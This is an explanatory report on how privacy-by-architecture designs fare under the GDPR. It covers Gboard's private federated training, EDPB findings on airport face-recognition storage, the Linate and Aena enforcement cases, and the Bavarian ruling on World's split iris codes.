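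Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a certain phone helped to train a model. The table shows how much studying the model could raise that probability, ignoring δ. Two rows use benchmarks from Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), which calls ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one.

| Guarantee | ε | Largest increase in the odds (e^ε) | A 1-in-1,000 suspicion can rise to |
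|---|---|---|---|
| Google's benchmark for "strong" | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
| Best Gboard model of 2023 (US English) | 4.49 | 89 times | 8% |
| Four of the seven Gboard models for re-ranking suggestions, 2023 | 9.01 | 8,200 times | 89% |
| Google's benchmark for "reasonable" | 10 | 22,000 times | 96% |
| Weakest Gboard model of 2023 (Portuguese in Portugal) | 13.69 | 880,000 times | 99.9% |

These worst cases assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who may know everyone else's data. Real attackers usually learn far less. Still, an ε of 9 rules out so little that a company wanting to convince an authority would do better to report the results of realistic attacks on the model.

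To obtain these guarantees, Google had each phone scale down its update if the update's overall size exceeded a fixed limit. The server then summed the updates and added random noise with a standard deviation seven times that limit. This hid any one phone's contribution, while patterns shared by thousands of phones still emerged over many rounds. Each further contribution from the same phone weakens the guarantee, so phones had to wait two to six days before taking part again.

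That makes it harder to protect people who use smaller languages. Only about 830,000 phones were available for Portuguese in Portugal, so a phone could take part up to eight times. In Brazil, with 16.6 million phones, the maximum was three, and the privacy guarantee was much stronger even though training took nearly seven times as many rounds.

The privacy measures caused little loss of accuracy. In live tests by Xu and colleagues, the private US English model was 0.11% more accurate than the non-private network it replaced, though users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. In Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Portugal, where Gboard had been using simpler models based on counts of word sequences, accuracy rose by 7.7% to 12.5%. By July 2025, all the Gboard language models trained on user data had such privacy guarantees (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*).

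Xu and Zhang also tried replacing some of the private text with imaginary phone conversations written by a large language model, which they used for the first stage of training. Before any training on users' phones, the resulting model's next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher than that of a model first trained on ordinary web text. After both models had trained on the phones, the difference was slight. Training on real typing still improved the model significantly, which supports Google's case that it needs the data. Xu and Zhang do not say how much typing would have been enough.

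*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) explains that privacy rules such as the GDPR had confined training for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to user data from 2018 or earlier. Its developers became willing to train on more recent typing once they adopted differential privacy. That decision reflected the company's own view of what the law allowed, which carries less weight than a ruling by an authority.

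Gboard's 2023 guarantee also required trust in Google, whatever the value of ε. Xu and colleagues state that it assumes a service provider "trusted to correctly implement the mechanism". Google's server added the noise, and nobody outside the company could check that it did. The mathematical limit on each phone's influence therefore relied on privacy by policy for its enforcement. The guarantee also covered only a single training run, not all the training a phone might contribute to over the years.

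### Letting encrypted text leave the phone

Google's later design replaces much of that trust with published code and special hardware, but it allows the text to leave the phone. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed that phones upload encrypted data that only programs approved in advance can decrypt. These programs run in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to prevent the computer's operator from reading its contents.

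It works as follows:

1. Google writes an *access policy* that names every program allowed to process the data and sets conditions such as the maximum ε. In the current version, it publishes the policy and the programs' code in a public log.
2. The phone checks that the policy is in the log and that its encryption key comes from a key service (which Eichner and colleagues call the *ledger*) running in the protected hardware.
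3. The phone encrypts its data, binds the policy to it cryptographically and uploads both.
4. When a program asks for the data, the key service checks the program against the policy. It releases the decryption key only if they match, and records the use.
5. The program computes its result, adds noise and releases only the noisy version to Google's staff.
6. After a set period the key service deletes its keys, which makes any remaining copies of the data unreadable.

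In one example policy, a first program selects the relevant fields from each upload, and a second adds them up with enough noise to keep ε at or below 1. Each program may read the data only once, because every run adds fresh noise and an analyst could remove most of the protection by averaging the answers from 100 runs.

The design also protects Ana if Ben's and Chloé's phones are fake, because the approved program adds all the noise itself.

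Google first used this system in Gboard to find new words, which is hard to do privately because the company wants popular slang but not unusual surnames. In the earlier method, each phone added noise to its own report. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, write that this took weeks and gave only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The new system counts words across all the phones, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words above a threshold. It gave a stronger guarantee of ε = ln 3, about 1.1, per phone per week, and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

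Google has since moved model training to the same system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones upload encrypted training data, from which Google's servers compute the updates. A phone needs to connect only once, so fewer drop out. For a Japanese model, the old system had used data from 8.5 million phones after 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

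Because all the uploads are available before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions and add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues compared a new English model with the one then in use, on 3.5 million phones each. People typed equally fast with both and corrected about as many words. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

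The privacy budget, measured in zCDP rather than ε, also fell by a factor of three, from 0.641 to 0.215. The improvement is smaller when converted to ε, which falls from about 7.5 to about 4.1 with the same δ as in 2023. The new guarantee is better, and outsiders can check it, but it is still well short of Google's own benchmark for a strong guarantee.

All of this depends on the hardware keeping data secret. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) found that an insider at Google could learn about a person's data from the length of encrypted messages between Google's machines. The software now adds random padding to those messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a cryptographic layer that Google has added for some statistics, which keeps individual reports encrypted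 even inside the hardware. Its first use is measuring how well Android's safety features work. The method can compute sums but can't run the arbitrary programs that train Gboard.

### Purpose limitation as a rule about programs

In Google's new system, each upload includes the list of permitted programs, and Google cannot lengthen that list later. To use people's typing to choose advertisements, the company would have to publish a new policy and collect the data again. With an ordinary database, a company can breach purpose limitation just by running a different program. Google's system also enforces storage limitation technically, by deleting the keys, although Daly and colleagues say the key service enforces the time limit only on a "best-effort basis".

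The system does not fully match the legal duty. Google writes the policies, and the phones check only that a policy is public, not that it is sensible. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a careless or malicious author could write a policy that protects people too little. Outsiders could detect this only if somebody reads the log. Users can opt out of the training, but few are likely to inspect a Python program before deciding.

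Approving a program also does not determine what Google will use it for. While an approved program is running, Google can supply parameters and even secret code that transforms each user's data separately. Auditors can confirm that the program still limits any one person's influence on the result, but they may not be able to tell exactly what Google is trying to learn. The policy does not control the result after its release. If Google trained a model to predict words and then used it to study which groups discuss which products, the key service could not prevent that second use. The GDPR would still apply to it if the model contained personal data or Google combined the model with data about individuals.

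### What Google and the supervisors each claim

Google's researchers assess their systems against four principles: data minimisation, anonymisation, transparency and control, and verifiability. The names resemble GDPR duties, but Eichner and colleagues describe minimisation as limiting "what data exists where, when, and who has access to it", whereas under the GDPR an organisation must first decide whether its purpose requires the data at all. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the claim that federated learning minimises data to a 2016 paper that cited a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy, which predates the GDPR.

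Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, examined the claim under EU law in a joint report from June 2025. They credit federated learning with several advantages over collecting all the data in one place (AEPD and EDPS, 2025). It may contribute to data minimisation, because the parties exchange updates instead of whole datasets. It can help controllers control access and prevent unlawful reuse, which supports accountability. With no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. When a controller processes sensitive data on a large scale, the method can improve its chances of showing that the processing is proportionate.

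The supervisors add that federated learning "does not influence the amount of training data to be used locally", a qualification missing from Google's version of minimisation. If a keyboard trains on ten years of messages, its provider must still justify using that many, even if they never leave the phone. The provider also needs a legal basis for the training on the phone, must tell people about it, and must keep the data secure there.

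The supervisors are more cautious about anonymity than engineers who treat a noisy average as anonymous by definition. They ask whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the devices exchange. They consider reconstruction difficult and likely to succeed for only a fraction of the data, but they still do not presume that updates are anonymous. An update from one phone reveals more than the combined model because it reflects only that user's data. The finished model needs its own assessment, since attackers may be able to extract training examples or work out whether a person's data was among them. The controller has to assess the risk case by case at the outset and inform people of it.

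This approach fits the evidence from Gboard. Suliman and Leith's results make it hard to call an unprotected update anonymous. An average over 6,500 phones with an ε near 4 is much easier to call anonymous, but an authority would still want to know who could see the individual updates before they were averaged.

The AEPD and EDPS suggest secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and differential privacy as safeguards, but warn that "no PET is a silver bullet" (a PET is a privacy-enhancing technology). Some of their advice conflicts. They recommend looking for unusual updates, because a participant can corrupt the model by sending false ones. But secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which makes it hard to identify the phone sending false ones. Checking for errors and bias is also harder when nobody can compare the data on different phones. Their report describes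 itself as a factual account, not an EDPS policy position, and does not judge any particular product.

It also describes a kind of federated learning that Gboard has begun to move away from. The supervisors define federated learning as keeping raw data where it is, and they credit it with data minimisation for that reason. In 2024 Google proposed a broader definition based on who controls the data and its uses instead of where the computation happens. Under that definition, uploading every user's encrypted typing still counts as federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presents the change as a way to train much larger models than a phone could handle.

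Google could argue only weakly that it has not collected text it cannot read, because a controller need not see the data, and Google chose the purpose, wrote the programs and runs the servers where those programs decrypt the text. Its stronger argument is that nobody can use the text for anything outside the published policy, which bears on purpose limitation and security. To satisfy data minimisation, Google would still have to explain why a keyboard needs to send the text to a server, when Google trained its keyboard models for years without doing so.

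## Face recognition at airports: four storage designs compared by the EDPB

The Gboard case leaves open how much it matters legally whether data stay on a person's phone or are stored encrypted on a company's server. The EDPB has compared these options for face recognition at airports. Several European airports were testing systems that let passengers show their face instead of their documents, and the systems stored the face data in different places. In February 2024 the French data-protection authority asked the EDPB which designs were compatible with the GDPR. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), which covers security checkpoints, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges, but not border control.

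### How a system matches faces

Two photographs of the same face are hard to compare directly because the light, angle and expression differ. Face-recognition systems therefore use a neural network to turn each photograph into a *biometric template*, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

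Suppose a template had only three numbers. A passenger registers with the template (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the camera at the gate later produces (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.14. A stranger's template, (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), is √(0.6² + 0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.02 from the registered one. If the system accepts any distance below 0.5, it lets the passenger through and stops the stranger. Lowering that limit would stop more impostors but also turn away more genuine passengers.

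*One-to-one* matching, or authentication, compares the face at the gate with the template of the person the passenger claims to be. *One-to-many* matching, or identification, searches a whole database to find out who the passenger is. One-to-many matching is more convenient because passengers don't have to present anything, but the operator needs everybody's template in one place and in readable form. It also creates more opportunities for error. If one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers gives a false match, a search through 10,000 templates has about a 10% chance of at least one false match.

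The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used in either way. The EDPB adds that people should treat such data as permanent. A person can't replace their face the way they can replace a leaked password.

### The four designs

In the design that keeps the template on the passenger's phone, the airport checks the passenger's identity once, creates the template and saves it to the phone without keeping a copy. At the checkpoint, the passenger shows a QR code containing the template, encrypted with a key that only the airport has. The checkpoint decrypts the template, compares it with a new camera image and deletes the data.

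In another design, the airport stores the encrypted template and the phone stores the key. The QR code contains the key, and the checkpoint uses an index number to fetch the right template from the database. A thief who copied the database would still need a separate key for each passenger.

The other two designs use one-to-many matching, one in a database at the airport and the other in an airline's cloud. Both also encrypt the data, but the operator holds the keys. The table gives the EDPB's findings on storage limitation, security under Articles 5(1)(f) and 32, and data protection by design and by default.

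| Where the template is kept | Who can read it | How long it is kept | Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Security, Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 | Design and default, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone | The checkpoint, briefly, when the passenger shows the code | On the phone, for example until the passport expires; at the checkpoint, only until the match is complete | Not assessed | Compatible in principle, with safeguards | Compatible in principle, with safeguards |
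| At the airport, with a key that only the passenger has | The checkpoint, briefly, when the passenger supplies the key | For example a year after the last flight, at most until the passport expires | Compatible in principle if the controller can justify the period | Compatible in principle, with safeguards | Compatible in principle, with safeguards |
| At the airport, under the operator's control | The airport operator | Typically 48 hours | No breach found | The measures described are insufficient | Incompatible |
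| In the cloud, under the airline's control | The airline and its cloud provider | Potentially as long as the customer has an account | Breach, on the information provided | The measures described are insufficient | Incompatible |

An airport can keep templates for a year or more and still pass the Board's assessment if only the passenger has the key, while an airport that deletes them after 48 hours fails. The Board explained that the storage period isn't decisive because the controller can change it. In this report's terms, a short storage period is privacy by policy, whereas an airport without the key cannot read the database even if it later changes its policy.

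The findings against the central databases also differ in strength. An operator might overcome the security objection by adding measures beyond those described, but the Board did not allow for this under Article 25, where it found that the processing "cannot be compatible" with the duty.

Even the two acceptable designs still require passengers to trust that their template is deleted, first after the airport creates it at registration and again after the checkpoint reads it. The EDPB therefore lists minimum safeguards, including matching at the checkpoint itself, keeping the checkpoint offline while it operates, and deleting data automatically. Operators must also prevent the data from being reused for other purposes, such as training, and check whether the system fails more often for people of a particular age, gender or race.

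### How one design can make another unlawful

The EDPB starts from data minimisation, which Article 25 requires controllers to build into their systems. Processing is unnecessary if the controller could achieve the same purpose as effectively by less intrusive means. Here the purpose is to move passengers through the airport faster. The EDPB considered that an airport could achieve a similar result with templates or keys on passengers' phones, or by having staff check documents, so it concluded that a database under the operator's control was unnecessary.

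To defend such a database, an airport therefore has to show that the database is well run and explain why a phone-based design would not achieve the same purpose.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison of effectiveness. The Board's test is whether an alternative would work "as effectively", but when it applies the test to the central databases, it asks only for "a similar result" and accepts that showing documents might take longer. Yet it allows an airport that stores templates on passengers' phones to justify face recognition by proving that it is faster than a human check. The Board therefore gives speed far less weight for the central design than for the phone design, and it gives no timings for either. Its argument is stronger when it compares the central database with the phone design, because the main inconvenience of the phone design is that passengers have to take out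 their phones.

Even with better timings, the EDPB might still have rejected the central databases, because it also weighed their risks against their benefits. A breach could expose many passengers' data at once and allow others to identify them elsewhere. The airport design kept identity details, templates and flight information in three separately encrypted databases, but the EDPB still considered the risk too high for a small gain in speed and convenience.

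The EDPB also treated people's control over their own data as a central element of Article 25. Passengers can delete a template from their phone or refuse to supply a key. Once the operator holds both the template and the key, passengers depend entirely on the operator's choices.

### What the Board left open

A design that the EDPB called "compatible in principle" may still be unlawful, because the EDPB did not examine the legal basis. The French authority assumed that passengers would consent, and the EDPB noted only that consent would have to be explicit and free. People who refuse must therefore not face significantly longer delays, and people who agree must not receive extra advantages. If the face-recognition lane is much faster, passengers may not be free to refuse it, but if it is only slightly faster, the benefit may be too small to justify using biometric data.

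The Board also left each controller to prove that it needs face recognition at all. Some countries do not require airlines to check passengers' identity at every point. Where staff do not compare a passenger with an identity document, the Board considers a face check excessive under the data-minimisation principle, even if the template stays on the passenger's phone.

The Opinion does not cover children, airport staff or stricter national laws. It also does not assess other ways of storing templates, such as splitting them among several computers.

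### Milan Linate: a template that was not on the phone

SEA, the company that runs Milan's airports, launched its FaceBoarding system at Linate on 7 May 2024, sixteen days before the Board adopted its Opinion. Passengers of ITA Airways and Scandinavian Airlines could register at a kiosk or through an app. In February 2025 SEA told the Italian data-protection authority that the system was structured like the airport database design that the Board had compared, but gave passengers much more control. SEA said the app put a passenger's identity details, photograph and template in a file stored only on the phone, and that SEA could not open this file unless the passenger chose to send it.

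Inspectors who visited the company in July 2025 found that the phone held the identity details and a selfie, but that the template was only in SEA's central system. In September Garante Privacy (2025), the Italian authority, ordered a provisional halt. The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), declared the processing unlawful on several grounds:

- SEA stored the templates centrally without giving passengers exclusive control over them. This matched the Board's airport database and breached Articles 5(1)(f), 25 and 32.
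- It did not encrypt the templates, although it encrypted the identity and boarding-pass data. The authority considered encryption necessary under Article 32 even with the templates in a separate database.
- It kept the templates of passengers in a long-term programme for up to 12 months, in breach of Articles 5(1)(e) and 32.
- Its privacy notice told app users that their template stayed exclusively on their smartphone. This was false and breached Article 13, which requires controllers to inform people about the processing.
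- Passengers who had not registered could also use the three FaceBoarding security gates, where the system made templates of their faces without a legal basis. This breached Articles 5(1)(a) and 6.

SEA replied that it had assessed the security risks in advance and protected the databases with separate servers, firewalls and access controls. It said that signs at the shared gates warned passengers about biometric processing, and that the system deleted the templates of unregistered passengers within 1.5 seconds. It added that only 24,550 of about 3.3 million passengers had registered, and that the authority had inspected an earlier trial in 2023 without objecting. Garante Privacy answered that the trial had used a different architecture and supplier. It also held that processing without a legal basis is unlawful however briefly it lasts.

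Nine in ten registered passengers had chosen the long-term programme, so many people evidently preferred not to register again for each flight. That did not help SEA, because the EDPB holds that processing must be necessary and proportionate even when people consent to it. Encrypting the templates, which SEA did two days before the September order, would not have been enough either, because as long as SEA held the keys, its system would still have matched the design the EDPB had rejected.

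When it suspended the service, SEA Milan Airports stressed that using it had been voluntary and that the authority had relied mainly on a "non-binding" opinion. The Opinion does not bind companies directly, but if a national authority departs from it, the Board can issue a binding decision on the matter, so the authorities have good reason to follow it. In its ruling, the Italian authority treated the match with the rejected design as enough to establish a breach of Article 25, and did not separately examine whether a phone-based system would have worked as well at Linate.

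SEA had deleted all the passengers' data by 8 October 2025, and Garante Privacy saw no need for further corrective orders. The published ruling has one operative point blacked out and does not show whether SEA was fined. SEA had 30 days to challenge the ruling in court.

It took an inspection to establish where the templates were, since SEA's letter and its privacy notice both placed them on the phone.

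### Aena: a fine for the missing justification

The Spanish authority reached its decision against Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, in a different way. Aena began trials in 2019 at Menorca, Barcelona and Madrid airports and registered more than 62,000 users, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. The non-profit Fundación Éticas and an anonymous individual complained, and Aena stopped the programme in June 2024.

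In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 for breaching Article 35, as the Majorca Daily Bulletin (2025) reported. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a *data-protection impact assessment* before starting high-risk processing. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out how the controller will deal with the risks. The AEPD also suspended all of Aena's biometric processing until the company produces a valid assessment.

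The AEPD found Aena's assessments inadequate. According to the law firm CMS, the assessments did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The fine therefore establishes only that Aena had not properly justified using its templates, not that it stored them unlawfully.

Aena (2025) replied that it had completed the assessments before the programmes began and that the AEPD was punishing an alleged breach of a "formal" obligation. It said passengers had given informed consent and no data had leaked. It called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court.

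The duty has practical force if an available alternative can make a design unlawful. A controller should compare its design with that alternative in its impact assessment. Without a proper comparison, an authority can't tell whether a less intrusive system would have been enough. Aena's point that no data leaked is relevant to the size of the fine, but it does not show that the company needed to collect the data.

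Outsiders have little chance to make the comparison themselves. In its *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, the AEPD refused a request for the case file, which included details of the architecture and storage, after Aena objected on grounds of public security and commercial secrecy. It also disclosed that it had neither produced nor commissioned any study of the system. The AEPD could fine Aena without one because the GDPR places the burden of proof on the controller.

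In another case from 2025, the AEPD accepted a biometric system to control entry to the premises of the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force. The system had no central database, and each user kept exclusive control of their biometric identifier, according to the law firm Augusta Abogados' *ALERTA PROTECCION DE DATOS EN EL USO DE DATOS BIOMETRICOS* (2025). The case differs from an airport in more than storage, because the AEPD also accepted that police premises need special protection for public security. It added that not every public building justifies biometric checks and that the controller must demonstrate the need in an impact assessment.

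On 3 December 2026 the AEPD (2026) published a new guide to biometric access control that could help operators. According to the announcement in El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), a biometric system can be necessary even when another method, such as a card or a code, exists. The controller must check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would be equally effective. This requirement is closer to the test the EDPB set out than to the looser comparison it made with slower document checks. An airport with good measurements could use the guide to argue that manual checks are no substitute for face recognition, but it would still have to explain why the templates could not stay on passengers' phones.

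## Iris codes split among several computers: World's claim that its data are anonymous

The EDPB's airport opinion did not cover systems that split a template among several computers. World, formerly called Worldcoin, does this with scans of people's irises. It gives each person one digital identity, a World ID, and uses the scan to stop anyone registering twice. World says it can no longer identify anyone from the scans once it has split them, and that the data are therefore anonymous. If that is right, architecture can take a biometric database of millions of people outside the GDPR.

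The Bavarian data-protection authority for the private sector (BayLDA) rejected World's claim that its data are anonymous in December 2024, for the version of the system it was then reviewing. Some passages of the published decision (BayLDA, 2025) are blacked out, including most of the contracts between the organisations involved.

### From scan to match

World wants websites to be able to check that a visitor is a human being with only one World ID, without learning who the visitor is. A new user installs an app, which creates a private key and a matching public key, and then visits an *Orb*, a spherical camera. As BayLDA describes it, registration originally worked like this:

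1. The Orb checks that a real person is standing in front of it, without a contact lens that carries a fake iris pattern.
2. It photographs the eyes and converts the pattern of each iris into a string of 0s and 1s, the *iris code*. It then deletes the photographs, unless the user has agreed to let World keep them for product development.
3. It signs the code digitally and sends it to World's servers.
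4. The servers compare the code with those of everybody already registered. If they find a match, they refuse the registration.
5. If there is no match, they store the code for future comparisons and publish the user's public key on a blockchain. The user receives some of the project's cryptocurrency.

From then on, the app can give a website a zero-knowledge proof that the user holds a private key matching one of the published keys, without revealing which one. World keeps the iris code only to recognise a person who tries to register again.

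Two scans of one eye never produce exactly the same code, so the software measures the fraction of bits that differ, called the *fractional Hamming distance*. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes World's codes as 12,800 bits long, each with a mask that marks bits to ignore, such as those blocked by an eyelash. If 10,000 bits are usable in both scans and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. Codes from different people differ in roughly half their bits, so a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 separates them from codes of the same eye. To allow for a tilted head, the software tries 31 rotations of each eye's code, or 62 database searches for every new user.

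### Computing a distance without the stored code

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a result from data split among them without any party seeing all of it. Suppose the stored code is 1011 and two companies, A and B, each hold a *share* of it. As with the masks in secure aggregation, the arithmetic wraps around, this time at 10. For each bit, the software gives A a random digit and B the digit that makes the total equal the bit. If the bit is 1 and A gets 7, B gets 4, because 7 + 4 = 11, which wraps around to 1. A is just as likely to get 7 when the bit is 0, so A learns nothing about the bit from its digit.

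Now a new code, 1110, arrives. It differs from the stored code in the second and fourth bits, so the distance is 2. The companies can compute this without reassembling the stored code. Each stored bit adds its own value to the distance where the new bit is 0, and 1 minus its value where the new bit is 1. The distance is therefore the number of 1s in the new code, plus the stored bits where the new code has a 0, minus the stored bits where it has a 1. Each company does these additions and subtractions on its own shares.

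| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Fourth bit | Contribution to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code, which neither company has | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| New code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 (the number of 1s) |
| Company A's shares | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 − 7 − 2 − 9 = −14, which becomes 6 |
| Company B's shares | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 − 4 − 8 − 2 = −7, which becomes 3 |

The total is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12, which becomes 2, the correct distance.

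World introduced a system of this kind on 15 May 2024. The two parties were Tools for Humanity, which develops the technology, and Worldcoin Europe, a Munich subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, which runs the project from the Cayman Islands. The system had a weakness, because both parties received every new code in readable form before World split it.

A subtler weakness was that Tools for Humanity learned the exact distance between each new code and each stored one, which can reveal stored bits. In the example, suppose the next user's code is 1111, at a distance of 1 from the stored code. It differs from the previous user's code, 1110, only in the last bit and is closer to the stored code, so the last stored bit must be 1. A company that kept enough new codes and distances could in principle work out the stored codes without seeing the other company's shares. Users had to trust Tools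 for Humanity not to do this, so the system still relied partly on privacy by policy.

The design by Bloemen and colleagues closes both gaps. The Orb splits the new code into shares before sending it to three parties. This makes the computation harder, because the parties must now multiply hidden bits by other hidden bits. If x and y are each the sum of three shares, their product has nine terms, such as x₁ × y₂. A party with one share of each number could compute only one term. In the basic protocol, each party therefore holds two of the three shares of every number and computes three terms. The parties also compare the distances with the threshold while everything is still in shares. They can then combine the answers for the whole database, so that the output reveals only whether the new code matched somebody's, not whose.

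Comparing iris codes split among several computers would until recently have been impractically slow. For a database of a million codes, the straightforward method requires the parties to exchange about 3 gigabytes of data to compute the distances. Bloemen and colleagues reduced this to 2 megabytes, and their system makes 4.29 billion comparisons a second with eight powerful graphics processors per party. These improvements make it harder for a company to argue that the method is not yet the state of the art.

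The protection works only if at least two of the three parties are honest, because any two of them together hold all three shares. It also assumes that all three follow the protocol. The mathematics cannot guarantee either condition, so the legal dispute is largely about who the parties are and who controls them.

### What the Bavarian authority decided

BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes in readable form from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024, in breach of the duty of security in Article 32. The Foundation replied that its encryption and access restrictions went far beyond industry standards. BayLDA considered that ordinary IT security might be enough for an online shop, but not for what could become the world's largest private biometric database. An 18-year-old who registers today will have the same irises for life, so BayLDA assessed the risks over about 80 years,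 during which governments and laws may change.

Firewalls and passwords do not help if a government orders the company to hand over codes that the company can read. Encrypting the database protects stolen disks and backups, but the codes are readable while the database is running, which is nearly always. A thief could match stolen codes against another iris-recognition system, or enter somebody's code into a search system for wanted criminals. BayLDA therefore required protection of the codes themselves, so that they stay unreadable even to an intruder who gets past every other barrier. It listed secure multi-party computation as one suitable method, if soundly designed and implemented. For a database like this one, the general duty of security therefore required privacy by architecture.

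World was already splitting iris codes into shares by then, but BayLDA put off examining the system in technical detail. It did decide that the shares were personal data, because splitting a code was "at most" pseudonymisation. The Foundation was the controller and the two companies holding the shares were its processors, so it could instruct them to merge the shares. BayLDA saw no significant difference between this arrangement and a company putting two of its own employees in charge of separate databases.

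The Foundation pointed to contracts that penalised the companies for merging the shares. BayLDA answered that the Foundation could change its instructions at any time and could release a company from the penalty. The organisations were also too closely linked to have opposing interests. Both companies used the same cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, so one attack there could expose both sets of shares. BayLDA left open the possibility of a different result if an independent third party processed some of the shares on its own authority.

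BayLDA also gave a broader reason, which applies whether or not anybody can merge the shares. The system exists to recognise people by their irises, and it does this just as well with shares as it did before. BayLDA wrote that "only the number of calculations has increased". It saw a contradiction in processing data to single people out and then denying that the data are personal.

This conclusion affected which legal basis World could rely on. World asked users to consent to the scan and the first comparison, but relied on legitimate interests to keep their codes for comparison with those of later users. BayLDA held that storing biometric data to identify people uniquely requires explicit consent, whether the data are readable codes or shares.

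BayLDA ordered the Foundation to erase, within a week of the decision becoming final, all the codes and shares its European operations collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. The Foundation must also give users a way to have their data erased, and must stop the comparisons until it offers this and obtains explicit consent. Most of these orders carry a penalty of €50,000 if the Foundation disobeys. BayLDA also reserved the right to impose fines.

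Erasure is particularly awkward for World because its system relies on keeping a record of everybody who has registered. A user who had their code erased could register again, collect more cryptocurrency and return to a website that had banned them. World offered erasure from 2 April to 8 May 2024, but then argued that it had no duty to erase the shares because they were not personal data. The improved protocol also makes it harder to find the shares that a particular user wants erased, because it hides which stored code matched.

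### The appeal

World appealed against the decision to a Bavarian court. The company said that it no longer had the iris codes and that the decision showed an urgent need for a clear EU definition of anonymisation, DL News reported. According to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*, Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said that the decision concerned old processes and that the system now split each code into three pieces.

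World also found less closely related organisations to hold the shares. By July 2025 they included the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff*. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, reacted favourably, comparing the shares to pieces of a puzzle. He said that the data would be anonymised as long as the shares' separation was "really enforceable and really guaranteed", and planned to have outside scientists evaluate the system.

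The appeal was still pending at that point. World did not have to stop operating while the court considered it, although the company had paused its German Orbs for what it called improvements. In October 2025 the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works asked the Austrian authority to examine whether the conditions for urgent temporary measures were met (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin*, 2025). BayLDA's annual report, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not mention World in its table of contents or index, which is weak evidence that the case did not end in 2025. If the appeal is still undecided, the orders to erase have not yet taken effect.

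### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

Since BayLDA's decision, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has clarified the law on which World's claim depends, in its September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. The EDPS considered that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data when Deloitte held them.

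The Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on whether each has means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. But it rejected the SRB's defence. The duty to inform people of the recipients of their data arises when the controller collects the data, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB, whether or not they were also personal data for Deloitte.

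Only the first half of this ruling helps World. A university that holds one share of each iris code sees random numbers, which may well be anonymous to the university. But World has a person's photograph and iris code when that person stands in front of an Orb, so it has to tell them who will receive the shares, even if the shares are anonymous to every recipient.

### The EDPB's draft tests

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, turn the judgment into a procedure. They define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. Data are anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

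The draft sets three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one individual.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect a record with information about the same individual from another source.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns an identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. (One way to check is to see whether the conclusion still follows when that person's record is left out, a test that matters more for AI models.)

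Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further, in particular by testing whether anybody could single out an individual.

A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the *contextual approach*, it assesses what each relevant party could realistically do, given that party's access, resources and other obtainable information. This follows the legal standard closely, but the controller may overlook somebody's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores the differences between parties and assesses whether identification is possible at all. This is more cautious, but the EDPB stresses that it is not a separate legal standard, so failing the simplified test does not by itself prove that data are personal.

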